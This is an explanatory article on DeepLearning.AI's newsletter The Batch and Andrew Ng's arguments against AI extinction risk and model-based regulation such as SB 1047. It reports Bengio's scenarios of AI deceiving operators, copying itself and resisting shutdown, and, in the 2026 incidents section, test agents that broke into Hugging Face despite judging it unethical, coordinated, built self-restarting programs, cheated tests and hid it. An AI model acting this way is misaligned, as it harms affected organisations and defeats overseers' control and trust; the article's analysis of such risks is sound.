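# The Batch: DeepLearning.AI's newsletter and Andrew Ng's skepticism of AI risk

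## What The Batch is, who writes it and whom it reaches

The Batch is a free weekly email newsletter about artificial intelligence, published by DeepLearning.AI, an online education company in Mountain View, California. Most issues open with a signed letter from the company's founder, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, followed by unsigned news items. Ng writes mostly about building software and finding work in AI. Since 2023, he has also used the letters to argue that AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity and that laws should govern what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. He has also argued in them that warnings of catastrophe often serve the interests of large companies and threaten models that anyone can download.

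Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Many writers prefer the broader term "existential risk", which also includes futures where people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens. Ng's letters mostly address extinction. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intent and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. The scientist Michael Nielsen calls it the most common argument for existential risk (Nielsen, 2026). He wrote this in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, the notice he put up in place of his online textbook when he decided he no longer wanted to help train people for the field.

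A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in the spring of 2023 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download, run and modify. Ng usually calls such models "open source".

### Andrew Ng

People listen to Ng's views on AI risk partly because he helped build the technology. He was born in London in 1976, earned his doctorate at Berkeley, taught at Stanford and directed its AI laboratory. In 2011 he co-founded Google Brain, Google's research team for deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies nearly all current AI. His team there taught a computer system to recognize cats in YouTube videos without telling it what a cat was. Journalists still mention this result, as in the Associated Press'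 *Amazon adds Andrew Ng, a leading voice in artificial intelligence*. From 2014 to 2017 he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, where he led an AI team of 1,300 people.

He is at least as well known as a teacher. In 2012 he co-founded Coursera, a platform for online courses, and he ran it jointly until 2014. He founded DeepLearning.AI in 2017. NACD's *Dr. Andrew Ng*, a profile from the US association of company directors, reports that more than 8 million people have taken an AI class from him. Many of the engineers who read The Batch presumably first learned about neural networks from him.

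### How an issue is put together

The first issue of The Batch, *Initializing Neural Networks Tutorial, Automatic Annotation, The Robots are Winning*, is dated 17 April 2019 and is the earliest in the newsletter's archive. In it, Ng told readers that his team was finishing the book *Machine Learning Yearning* and meanwhile wanted to send regular updates on AI, "with an emphasis on helping you build a career or business in it." The current numbering starts four months later, on 21 August 2019, with the letter *DeepLearning.AI Opens Medellin Office*.

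The Batch has covered bad news about AI from the start. Its lead item in April 2019 was about research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that machines had recently put people out of work faster than new jobs appeared. The writers were still trying out headings then, such as "Silver lining", "Smart take" and "The hitch". By August, in The Batch's *Clothes That Thwart Surveillance, DeepMind in the Hot Seat, BERT's Revenge*, they had settled on most of the ones they use now. An item opens with "What's new", followed by "How it works", "Behind the news", "Yes, but" and "Why it matters" as the story needs them. Research items often add "Key insight" and "Results". Items end with "We're thinking", where the writers give an opinion in the first person plural. In that August issue, they reported the psychologist Gary Marcus's attack on deep learning and said they disagreed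 with him, but still cheered him on.

Who "we" refers to is harder to establish. The archive credits its items to "Analytics DeepLearning.AI", which is an account, not a person. Ng may well approve of the news items, but they cannot be treated as his own views in the way his letters can.

Issue 200 of The Batch, *Bengio, Too, is Anxious About AI; LAION Tests Copyright Law*, came out in June 2023 and has all the parts, with an unusual tension between them. The week before, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Ng wrote his letter about the statement. He said that he respected the signers but could not see how AI would cause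 extinction, and he asked readers whom he should talk to.

The news item directly below it reported that Bengio had told the BBC he felt "lost" over AI's potential for misuse, and had begun to question the value of his life's work. He feared that militaries, terrorists or people with a personal grudge could use AI to do harm, for instance by developing chemical weapons. He wanted governments to register AI developers and regulate them much as they do drug companies and aircraft makers, and he wanted computer scientists to undergo ethical training and certification. He had also signed the extinction statement and, in March, a call from the Future of Life Institute for a six-month pause in training models more advanced than GPT-4.

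The "Behind the news" section covered Bengio's standing in the field, including his part in developing an early attention mechanism, a technique today's language models rely on. Under "Why it matters", the writers acknowledged that there is "little doubt that AI poses hazards". They noted that people disagree about which hazards are most pressing, and that LeCun had played down some of Bengio's concerns. In the brief "We're thinking" section, they said that AI builders have an ethical responsibility to minimize harm, and wished Bengio the best for the rest of a "stellar career".

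The item is fair to Bengio, and nobody in it tries to rebut him, but it gives little detail on the point that mattered most that week. The writers mentioned that Bengio had written a blog post describing how rogue AIs that pursue their own goals might come about and do catastrophic harm, but they did not include his explanation. Subscribers who had just read Ng wondering, earlier in the same issue, how AI could possibly cause extinction had to go elsewhere to find the Turing Award winner's account.

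The rest of the issue was more ordinary. One item covered Falcon, a language model with 40 billion parameters from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which had just narrowly overtaken Meta's LLaMA to lead a public ranking of open models. The writers called it "open source" and said that permissive licenses were letting independent teams compete with big technology companies. Another item described how volunteers had assembled LAION's huge image dataset for about $10,000 and become involved in a copyright dispute. The last explained AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that finds faster ways to multiply matrices. "A message from DeepLearning.AI" appeared between the news items and advertised courses on AI for public health, climate change and disaster management. The issue ended with four job openings at the company, under the heading "Work With Andrew Ng".

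The newsletter regularly carries a sponsor's message in the middle, and the sponsor is usually DeepLearning.AI itself. In April 2019, the message promoted a course on the software library TensorFlow. In a November 2026 issue, *Jensen Huang's Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's IPO*, it advertised tickets to AI Dev, the company's developer conference.

The letters differ from the news in voice as well as signature. Ng writes as "I", reminisces, praises friends and tells readers what to do, and he signs off with "Keep building!" (in 2019 it was "Keep learning"). In the November 2026 issue, for example, the letter and the lead news item were both about Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Ng paid tribute to Huang and recalled his early support for Ng's push to train neural networks on graphics chips, while the news item covered the scandal behind the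 resignation.

Letters also promote products and services, sometimes in the course of an argument. In *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*, Ng discussed a survey by the publicity firm Edelman in which 49% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it. He blamed some of the distrust on hype about danger and admitted that AI has real problems. He proposed training as part of the remedy and promised that DeepLearning.AI would "continue to lead the charge" in providing it.

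### The Halloween issue

Every Halloween, The Batch changes its layout and covers several current fears about AI, each under the headings "The fear", "Horror stories", "How scared should you be" and "Facing the fear". Ng called this an annual tradition in *Halloween 2026* (2026), whose lead item was about AI agents that had acted beyond their developers' intent.

The issue of 29 October 2025 had four such items, and the one on chatbots illustrates the method. The Batch (2025) first described the fear that language models, being agreeable, persuasive and tireless, can affirm a user's mistaken beliefs and draw the person further into them. It then reported that a software developer in Toronto had spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward after ChatGPT persuaded him that he was living in a simulation, and that the families of two teenage boys who had killed themselves were suing chatbot companies.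 To gauge how scared readers should be, it cited Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, who considered such cases rare and more likely in people with existing mental-health problems, though not confined to them. It concluded that "AI psychosis" had affected very few people as far as anyone knew, and recommended regular contact with other people.

The remaining items went the same way, with varying degrees of comfort at the end:

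- On the fear that AI investment is a bubble, the writers cited an estimate by the consultants Bain & Co. that the spending would need $2 trillion in annual AI revenue by 2030 to pay off. They answered that most technology bubbles have not been calamitous.
- On publishers who block the software that gathers training data, they advised developers to crawl more gently and pay for licenses.
- On autonomous weapons they had less to offer. By commanders' accounts drones were causing 70 to 80 percent of casualties in Ukraine, and the writers conceded that such weapons "show no sign of yielding" to calls for a ban. They hoped for new treaties, and for drones as a deterrent.

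None of the four was about extinction. The introduction came closest, with a line about "digital tricksters that pursue their own aims at our expense". Ng used his letter that week to launch DeepLearning.AI Pro, a membership covering more than 150 programs, rather than to write about fear. An advertisement for Landing AI, another of his companies, appeared further down.

### Readers

The Batch describes itself as news and perspective "for engineers, executives, and enthusiasts", and *Stay Ahead in AI*, a notice from the company on DeepLearning.AI's community forum, promised them "hype-free" analysis. DeepLearning.AI calls The Batch "the largest weekly AI newsletter", but there seems to be no independent count of its subscribers. The claim also excludes daily newsletters such as The Rundown AI, which has over 2 million subscribers according to *The 5 Best AI Newsletters to Subscribe to in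 2026*, a guide from the coaching company Leland. In early 2026, DeepLearning.AI's home page also invited visitors to join "over 7 million people" learning to use and build AI, but that is the company's own count of learners, not newsletter subscribers. Leland's guide recommends The Batch to machine-learning engineers and AI researchers, which fits its content.

The index of The Batch listed 361 issues in the spring of 2026, about what you would expect if the newsletter had come out every week since April 2019.

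Ng's arguments also reach people who don't receive the newsletter. He posts them on X and LinkedIn, and in June 2023 he asked readers to reply to his posts there. The trade press also covers them. On 17 September 2026 the technology site The Next Web published *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026), which noted that he had told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023. The Batch's own issue on the subject, *Who's Responsible for Irresponsible AI?* (2026), is dated the next day.

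In that issue Ng remarked that he had "written frequently" about overhyped fears of AI. That is fair, but such letters are a small part of what he writes. The spring 2026 index gives the opening lines of 15 letters, going back to December 2025. Only one is directly about risk or regulation, an attack on what Ng calls the "anti-AI coalition". The next 12 letters included two more, one on AI regulation and one on the power of the US government and Anthropic to restrict access to frontier models. The total is three of 27, or about one in nine. A generous count would also include letters on opposition to data centers, on US policies that drive allies away from American AI, and on the fear of mass unemployment, for a total of six. The other 21 are about topics such as coding agents, careers and education, and five of those announce a course or tool of Ng's own. This is a rough estimate from titles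 and first lines, and it stops before September 2026, when risk returned to the top of the newsletter.

### Ng's business interests

Ng earns his living from AI in several ways. DeepLearning.AI sells courses and memberships, though its course videos are free to watch. It often creates the courses with leading AI companies, including Google and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, according to company text reproduced by the profile site Lessie AI. OpenAI supplied a speaker for DeepLearning.AI's New York conference in late 2026.

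Ng is managing general partner of AI Fund, a venture studio he founded in 2017 that helps entrepreneurs start AI companies and invests in them. He is also executive chairman of Landing AI, which makes computer-vision software. The World Economic Forum's *Andrew Ng* lists him as managing partner and co-founder of another firm, AI Aspire.

Ng still chairs Coursera. In July 2026, Coursera invested $100 million for a one-third stake in LearnVector, a new AI tutoring company that Ng founded and runs as chief executive (Dina, 2026, *Coursera backs Andrew Ng's new AI startup with $100m*). LearnVector expects to have products to show by early 2027.

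Ng has sat on Amazon's board since April 2024, when he took the seat of former MTV chief Judy McGrath, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon adds AI heavyweight Andrew Ng to board of directors* (2024). Shareholders elect every director each year, most recently on 20 May 2026, according to Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026). Oxfam America and four other groups urged a vote against three members of the board's nominating and governance committee, including Ng, in *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)*, a statement on the site of the investor network PRI. Ng appears to have kept his seat, since VectorShift, which compiles profiles of directors, still listed him as a director in July 2026.

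Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The Associated Press reported that Amazon had invested $4 billion by the time Ng joined its board, but that figure is from 2024 and may not reflect Amazon's current stake.

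## Why Ng thinks AI will not cause human extinction

Ng's skepticism is older than most of these business interests. In 2015, when he was still at Baidu, he said he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars, which might be a problem one day, but nobody had landed there yet.

Ng still thought powerful AI was far off when the Future of Life Institute proposed its six-month pause. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, a letter from spring 2023, he wrote of a "decades-long journey toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most or all mental work). He called loss of control unlikely and complained that "doomsayers" had done a better job than optimists of telling the public what AI was about.

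He was more hesitant to dismiss the extinction statement that Hinton and Bengio signed. In his June 2023 letter about it, *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, he said he felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind" and promised to consult people who disagreed with him and report back. That month he recorded a conversation with Hinton. They agreed that AI scientists should work toward a consensus on risk, as climate scientists had on warming, and that language models understand the world to some extent. He also talked to Bengio.

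Neither man changed his mind. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, his letter in The Batch of 25 October 2023, Ng reduced what people had told him to a couple of unattributed examples. Someone might use AI to make a bioweapon, or an AI system might inadvertently drive humans extinct, as humans have done to other species. He found all this "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". The unsigned introduction to the same issue mocked the pause proposal by suggesting a six-month halt to the Earth's orbit.

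On 6 December 2023 Ng presented his case to a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell also submitted statements, so the forum is the closest thing to a written debate between Ng and his opponents. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* repeats much of the October letter and adds a numerical estimate of the risk.

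After the forum, Ng told his readers that he had given GPT-4 a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, asked it to cut carbon emissions and pointed out that humans cause most of them. However he worded the request, GPT-4 did not use the function. *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat*, an article by Thubron, had the subtitle "It didn't work, obviously". The experiment was a fair check on the crudest version of the fear, in which a machine takes an order too literally, but it tested only one chatbot, in a situation that looked a lot like a test.

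Ng's wording has hardly changed since. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, from October 2024, he wrote that takeover scenarios were based "less on science than science fiction". In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science", as Constantin reported, and that the industry was promoting them for publicity and to shape regulation. He was contradicting Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, both of whom he had once worked with. Both had just urged the industry to slow down, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

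### Are the scenarios too vague?

Ng told the senators that most arguments for extinction boil down to "it could happen". Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, gave them rather more than that. He described three ways in which an AI system could end up with a harmful goal:

- Someone could deliberately tell a powerful system to put its own survival first.
- Developers could fail to give it the goals and limits they intended, because nobody knows how to do so reliably.
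- Developers train models by rewarding behavior they like, and a capable enough model might come to pursue the reward itself, then take control from its operators so that it can supply its own.

In each case, Bengio argued, the system would have a reason to keep people from shutting it down. It might deceive them, copy itself to other computers or plant security holes in banks and communication networks. He also described a slower route that needs no rogue machine, in which companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because their rivals do, and human oversight weakens because checking those decisions costs too much.

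Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, began with what he called the King Midas problem, in which a machine pursues exactly the objective people gave it, but that objective is wrong. He referred the senators to four works with detailed scenarios, including his own *Human Compatible* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He answered the charge of science fiction by writing that films like *Terminator* have taught people to worry about machines becoming conscious, when the problem is their competence. A person loses to a chess program because it plays better, whether or not it feels anything.

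So Ng's complaint is unfair about how people might lose control of AI, but fairer about what would happen next. Neither Bengio nor Russell explained step by step how an AI system that nobody can stop would lead to everyone's death. Russell came closest when he listed things AI systems could do without a body: order DNA synthesis online, hire people, and perhaps get access to remotely piloted weapons. A weak chess player can know that he will lose without foreseeing the winning moves, and the same seems true of people facing such a system. But this doesn't help much in determining whether the result would be extinction or some lesser disaster.

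### Proving a negative

Ng's best-known line on the subject is that he can't prove AI won't kill everyone, any more than he can prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out. He used it in both the October letter and the Senate statement.

This argument works against anyone who thinks a bare possibility is enough to justify alarm. But Bengio and Russell wanted developers, rather than skeptics, to provide the proof. Developers would have to show that a powerful system is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with a new medicine. Ng could object that this only asks developers for the same impossible proof. Russell admitted that "safe" is too ill-defined a requirement, and suggested that developers at least prove a few narrower things, such as that their systems will not replicate themselves or break into other computers.

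The comparison also leaves out that researchers test AI systems all the time, whereas nobody can run experiments on hostile aliens. Bengio accepted that people can be only so sure about dangers nobody has reproduced in a laboratory, but he said all the academic work he knew of pointed to catastrophe as "a distinct possibility, not a remote one".

### Earlier panics

In his June 2023 letter, Ng borrowed the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that every new technology sets off a predictable moral panic. He recommended the website Pessimists Archive, which collects old examples, such as claims that elevators would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. Ng added that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had warned about AI when deep learning took off about ten years earlier. The new wave of warnings felt similar to him, though more intense and with "buy-in from prominent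 scientists".

You can't work out how often alarms are false without also counting the warnings that turned out to be right, and Ng conceded to the Senate that the internet and social media had brought "significant downsides". Musk, Gates and Hawking are also an odd example, because they were worried about machines far more capable than any that existed at the time, so ten years without a disaster could not have proved them wrong.

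Other participants in the forum argued that AI is unlike earlier technologies. Malo Bourgon, who runs the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) that the approach of the last fifty years would not work for the general AI systems that were coming. Bengio agreed that society often does well to wait for a technology's problems and then react, but he thought AI was different, partly because its leading developers admit that it could do extreme harm. Elevator companies did not warn that elevators might end civilization. Ng's answer is that AI companies have something to gain from such warnings, which is a separate argument that needs its own evidence.

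### Does the fear do harm?

Ng's evidence here is thin. In October 2023 he wrote that high-school students taking Kira Learning courses had said they were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might lead to human extinction and didn't want to be part of that. Kira Learning is a portfolio company of AI Fund, Ng's venture studio. He did not say how many students had said this or whether any had chosen a different career. He told the Senate much the same, and added that lawmakers might spend their limited time on imaginary catastrophes at the expense of AI products that are dangerous now.

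LeCun and the AI researcher François Chollet similarly warned that people who believe catastrophe is inevitable may become depressed and anxious and stop looking for solutions, according to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*.

Fear has plausibly turned some people away from AI, and not only impressionable teenagers. Michael Nielsen, for example, withdrew his textbook. Whether this is harmful depends on how large the risk is, and people's reactions are not evidence of that. If the risk is negligible, students are giving up good careers for nothing. If it is substantial, some of them have made a defensible moral choice, and others might do more good by going into safety research.

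### One in 10 million

Ng did try to say how large it is. His Senate statement recommends a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that breaks a hard question into steps, guesses a probability for each and multiplies them. For an AI takeover that ends in extinction within the next 100 years, he used three steps:

1. One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Ng put this at less than 0.1%.
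2. Other leading AI systems fail to identify it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1%.
3. The rogue system gains the ability to kill every human, for instance through nuclear weapons: less than 1%.

The product of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.01 is one in 10 million. Ng noted that at that rate, AI would be expected to cause human extinction about once in a billion years. He called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but said he believed the risk was "vanishingly small" regardless.

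Multiplying the probability of extinction by the 8 billion people now alive gives the expected number of deaths, which is the average over all possible outcomes. The table adds other estimates. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang told an interviewer there was "a 0% chance" of AI doom. Hinton's figure is the one a questioner quoted at an event with Senator Bernie Sanders, according to a transcript from the newsletter Pekingnology.

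| Estimate | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | 0% | 0 |
| Ng | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| A 5% estimate | 5% | 400 million |
| Hinton | 10 to 20% | 800 million to 1.6 billion |

Ng's figure of 800 expected deaths over a century comes to eight a year, and few governments would reorganize an industry to prevent that many. If the figure were 400 million, it would be hard to name a more urgent problem. Both sides agree on how bad extinction would be but disagree about its probability, and the 5% figure is half a million times Ng's.

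The 5% matches the median answer in a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Because that question covers more than extinction, 400 million is too high an estimate of expected deaths based on the survey. In a smaller 2025 survey, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about their attitudes rather than their probability estimates, and 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and try to preserve themselves. The experts who worried least were also the least familiar with such ideas.

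Ng would give little weight to a survey median. He told the Senate that we need something better than appeals to authority and averages of people's opinions, and he cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on how people overestimate the chance of disasters they can easily picture. He has a point about surveys, since researchers who can build a language model have no special training in forecasting human extinction. The Kahneman argument is weaker because it explains why people overestimate very small risks but doesn't show that this risk is very small.

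Ng's own figure is the product of three guesses and is very sensitive to them. If each step has a 10% chance, the answer becomes one in 1,000, or 8 million expected deaths. Reaching 5% would take something like 50%, 50% and 20%. Those numbers would be absurd for GPT-4 but less so for a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, which is what Bengio and Russell were worried about. The weakest part of Ng's estimate seems to be that it covers a hundred years, while his reasons for the first and smallest number are about the AI of 2023. "Today's advanced AI systems", he wrote, already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm.

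The multiplication also works only if the second and third numbers are the chances of those steps *given* that the earlier ones have happened. A system able to go badly wrong without its developer noticing would probably be harder than average for other systems to catch. And if companies train their leading models in similar ways, the models meant to detect the failure might have the same fault.

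The one-in-10-million figure covers only one scenario. It excludes Bengio's gradual handover of decisions, and it also excludes bioweapons, which Ng discussed separately. He compared asking AI for help with a bioweapon to asking ChatGPT how to win an Olympic medal, because the advice may be sound but the work remains very hard. Most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to agree. As an early warning sign, he expected AI to let drug companies produce large numbers of new cures quickly and cheaply before it let a small terrorist group design dangerous organisms. This is one of the more useful ideas in the statement because people can check it, though it assumes that drug companies would gain these abilities before terrorists did.

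### The agent incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. It emerged five days later that no human had been behind the attack, according to The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* (2026). The attackers were OpenAI models that the company had been testing. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reported that members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened. The Halloween issue of The Batch reported that since the spring, agents under test at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had acted beyond their developers' intent, and some had broken into other organizations' systems.

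Ng responded in his opening letter to the 18 September issue of The Batch. He saw no increase in extinction risk over the previous few months. He said people should take the change in AI's ability to attack computer systems seriously, but that it would not end the world. He thought the press had exaggerated the Hugging Face attack. Publications emphasized a swarm of 1,200 agents, he wrote, but his laptop was running about 1,300 processes as he typed. He blamed OpenAI's buggy test environment and monitoring. He also objected to treating agents as if they were people, and said that he, not his hammer, is at fault if he misses a nail and dents the wall.

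As a point about responsibility, this is sensible. OpenAI should answer for what its agents do. As a description of what happened it is less convincing, and the best evidence against it is in Ng's own newsletter. The unsigned Halloween item stated that the agents which broke into Hugging Face "recognized the intrusion as out of bounds and unethical" and went ahead anyway. A hammer that dents the wall hasn't first worked out that its owner would object. The item also reported that the agents had assigned work to one another, and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. The processes on Ng's laptop presumably don't do that. (It put the number that actually broke in at about 700, so the press had exaggerated after all, though Ng had called the figure of 1,200 "technically accurate".)

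For the first step of the Senate estimate, Ng had reasoned that AI systems were unlikely to go rogue because they already knew what people wanted of them. In July the agents apparently did know, but they broke into a company anyway. This removes the main reason he gave for a number as low as 0.1%, though the number could still be right, since breaking into a company is very far from deciding to wipe out humanity.

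The evidence on the second step is mixed. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own, then used AI to analyze about 17,600 actions the agents had taken, which is roughly the kind of defense Ng had predicted. But OpenAI said that monitors that follow a model's reasoning would have flagged the breach more than a day ahead, and that it had not used them on those tests. Other agents also joined the attack instead of reporting it.

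Loss of control means that agents act against their developers' intent and that nobody can reliably stop them. These agents clearly did the first, but the second was true only for a while and on a small scale. They built programs that restarted when someone deleted them, which is uncomfortably close to the self-replication that Russell had wanted developers to rule out, but people regained control.

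None of this bears on the third step. According to the Halloween item, the agents were working together only to get through a test, and most of them had already cheated their way to the right answers and were trying to hide it. They showed no sign of wanting to harm people or of being able to kill everyone. Someone who thought in June 2026 that extinction was practically impossible because AI systems do as they're told would have had a very good reason to change their mind in July, but someone who thought so because no AI could ever cause it would not.

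Ng conceded in September that today's agents are "not predictable", but he expected sound engineering to make them extremely safe. The Halloween item reached the same conclusion and recommended better software engineering and safety practices over a pause. Some such measures were already in place. Anthropic had cut its internal tests off from the live internet until it could rely on its monitoring, and OpenAI said it had done the same for its riskier research.

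Ng opposes a pause because he thinks engineers have to discover problems by experience before they can fix them, so a ten-year pause would delay the fixes by about ten years. He also thinks America's adversaries would not slow down. The Hugging Face attack fits his account quite well, since people found out what went wrong and the companies changed how they test. His argument works well for failures like the one in July, but people can learn this way only if they survive their mistakes, and Bengio warned the Senate about failures that nobody would get a chance to fix.

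## Regulating uses instead of models: SB 1047 and after

Ng would rather fix AI systems than pause them, but he doesn't oppose all AI regulation. He favors application-based regulation, which sets rules for particular uses of AI, such as medical devices or hiring. He opposes model-based regulation, which sets rules for developing or releasing a model regardless of how it is used. Between June and October 2024, he wrote at least three letters against SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against disasters.

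### Motors, blenders and bombs

Ng explained his principle on 5 June 2024 in *Blenders Versus Bombs*. An electric motor is a technology, he wrote, and it becomes an application when someone puts it in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. The law might prevent some bombs, but people would also lose their blenders and dialysis machines. He argued that lawmakers can judge a blender much more sensibly than a motor, and that they can ban some products outright, such as certain munitions. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. Ng credited Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with the general claim that safety is a property of applications, not models.

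The AI researcher Jeremy Howard had sent Wiener a similar argument that spring. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, he compared a model to a word processor or web browser, whose maker can't ensure that nobody will ever use it to do harm.

This is a good argument about ordinary harms. The same language model might help a child with homework and help a hospital decide which patients to see first, and a regulator worried about patients should look at the hospital's system. The argument is weaker for the harms that SB 1047 was about. Someone who builds a biological weapon is already breaking the law and won't submit the project for approval, so the developer is the only party a regulator can deal with in advance. And while a motor adds little to a bomb, a model might supply expertise that the bomb maker lacks. Governments control enriched uranium without waiting to see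 what people make of it. Whether a given model is more like a motor or uranium depends on what it can do, which somebody has to test.

Some dangers don't involve an application. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so rules about finished products would not have covered them.

Ng pointed out that there was no known way to stop people from fine-tuning an open-weight model (training it further on new data) to remove its safeguards. He concluded that developers could not reasonably be held responsible for the results. The same evidence can also support checking models for danger before release, because nobody can do much afterwards.

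### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied only to "covered models", which were those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The most advanced models of mid-2024 had taken roughly a tenth as many operations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new one if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but it could adjust the dollar thresholds only for inflation.

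The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant any of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it
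- other harms of comparable severity.

It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, have a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol describing its tests for critical harm. The developer had to publish the protocol but could black out trade secrets and security details. The shutdown duty covered only training and copies under the developer's control, not copies that other people had downloaded. Before release, the developer had to run the tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

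Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. They could not silence or punish employees who reported violations. Employees could also report a dangerous model too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also sue for damages or ask a court to order a developer to comply.

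Earlier drafts were harsher. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, lists the main changes that Wiener accepted that August. Wiener dropped the threat of prosecution for perjury and a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. He replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk, and added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. The newsletter From the New World, which opposed the bill, complained that the division had gone "in name only" because a Board of Frontier Models remained. The board did remain, with nine members instead of five, but the amendments moved the division's main duties to an existing state agency.

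### Which of Ng's objections still held?

Ng's June letter attacked the version of SB 1047 that the Senate had passed in May. He wrote his next letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, after an Assembly committee had revised the bill in June but before the August amendments.

| Ng's objection | Version he addressed | The final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't ensure that a model has no "hazardous capability" | May | Dropped the term and asked for reasonable care |
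| Developers must certify compliance under penalty of perjury | June | Required a signed statement, without the perjury clause |
| A small board could extend the rules to small teams | June | Exempted fine-tuning that cost $10 million or less |
| The duties are too vague | June | Still relied on words like "reasonable" and "appropriate" |
| Developers answer for other people's misuse | May | Kept this in a narrower form |
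| Compliance costs shut out open-source teams | June | Spared small teams, but not groups training the largest models |

He had a strong case in June. The May version required developers to judge before training a model whether it could be dangerous, and the committee itself called this confusing. By September the objections about perjury and small teams no longer applied.

The complaint about vagueness still applied, but "reasonable care" is also the usual standard in negligence suits against doctors and car makers. Courts have had far less practice applying it to AI, so Ng's fear of unpredictable juries was fair. One of his examples was unfair, because he quoted a duty to prevent misuse of a model and "all covered model derivatives", followed by an ellipsis. In the final bill the next words are "controlled by the developer", which also appear in the committee's summary of the June version.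 Without those words, a developer seems to be responsible for guarding copies on strangers' computers.

In Ng's analogy, a motor maker is liable whenever anyone misuses a motor. Under the final bill, however, a developer faced a penalty only if it had broken one of its own duties, and harm counted as critical harm only if the model had caused or materially enabled it.

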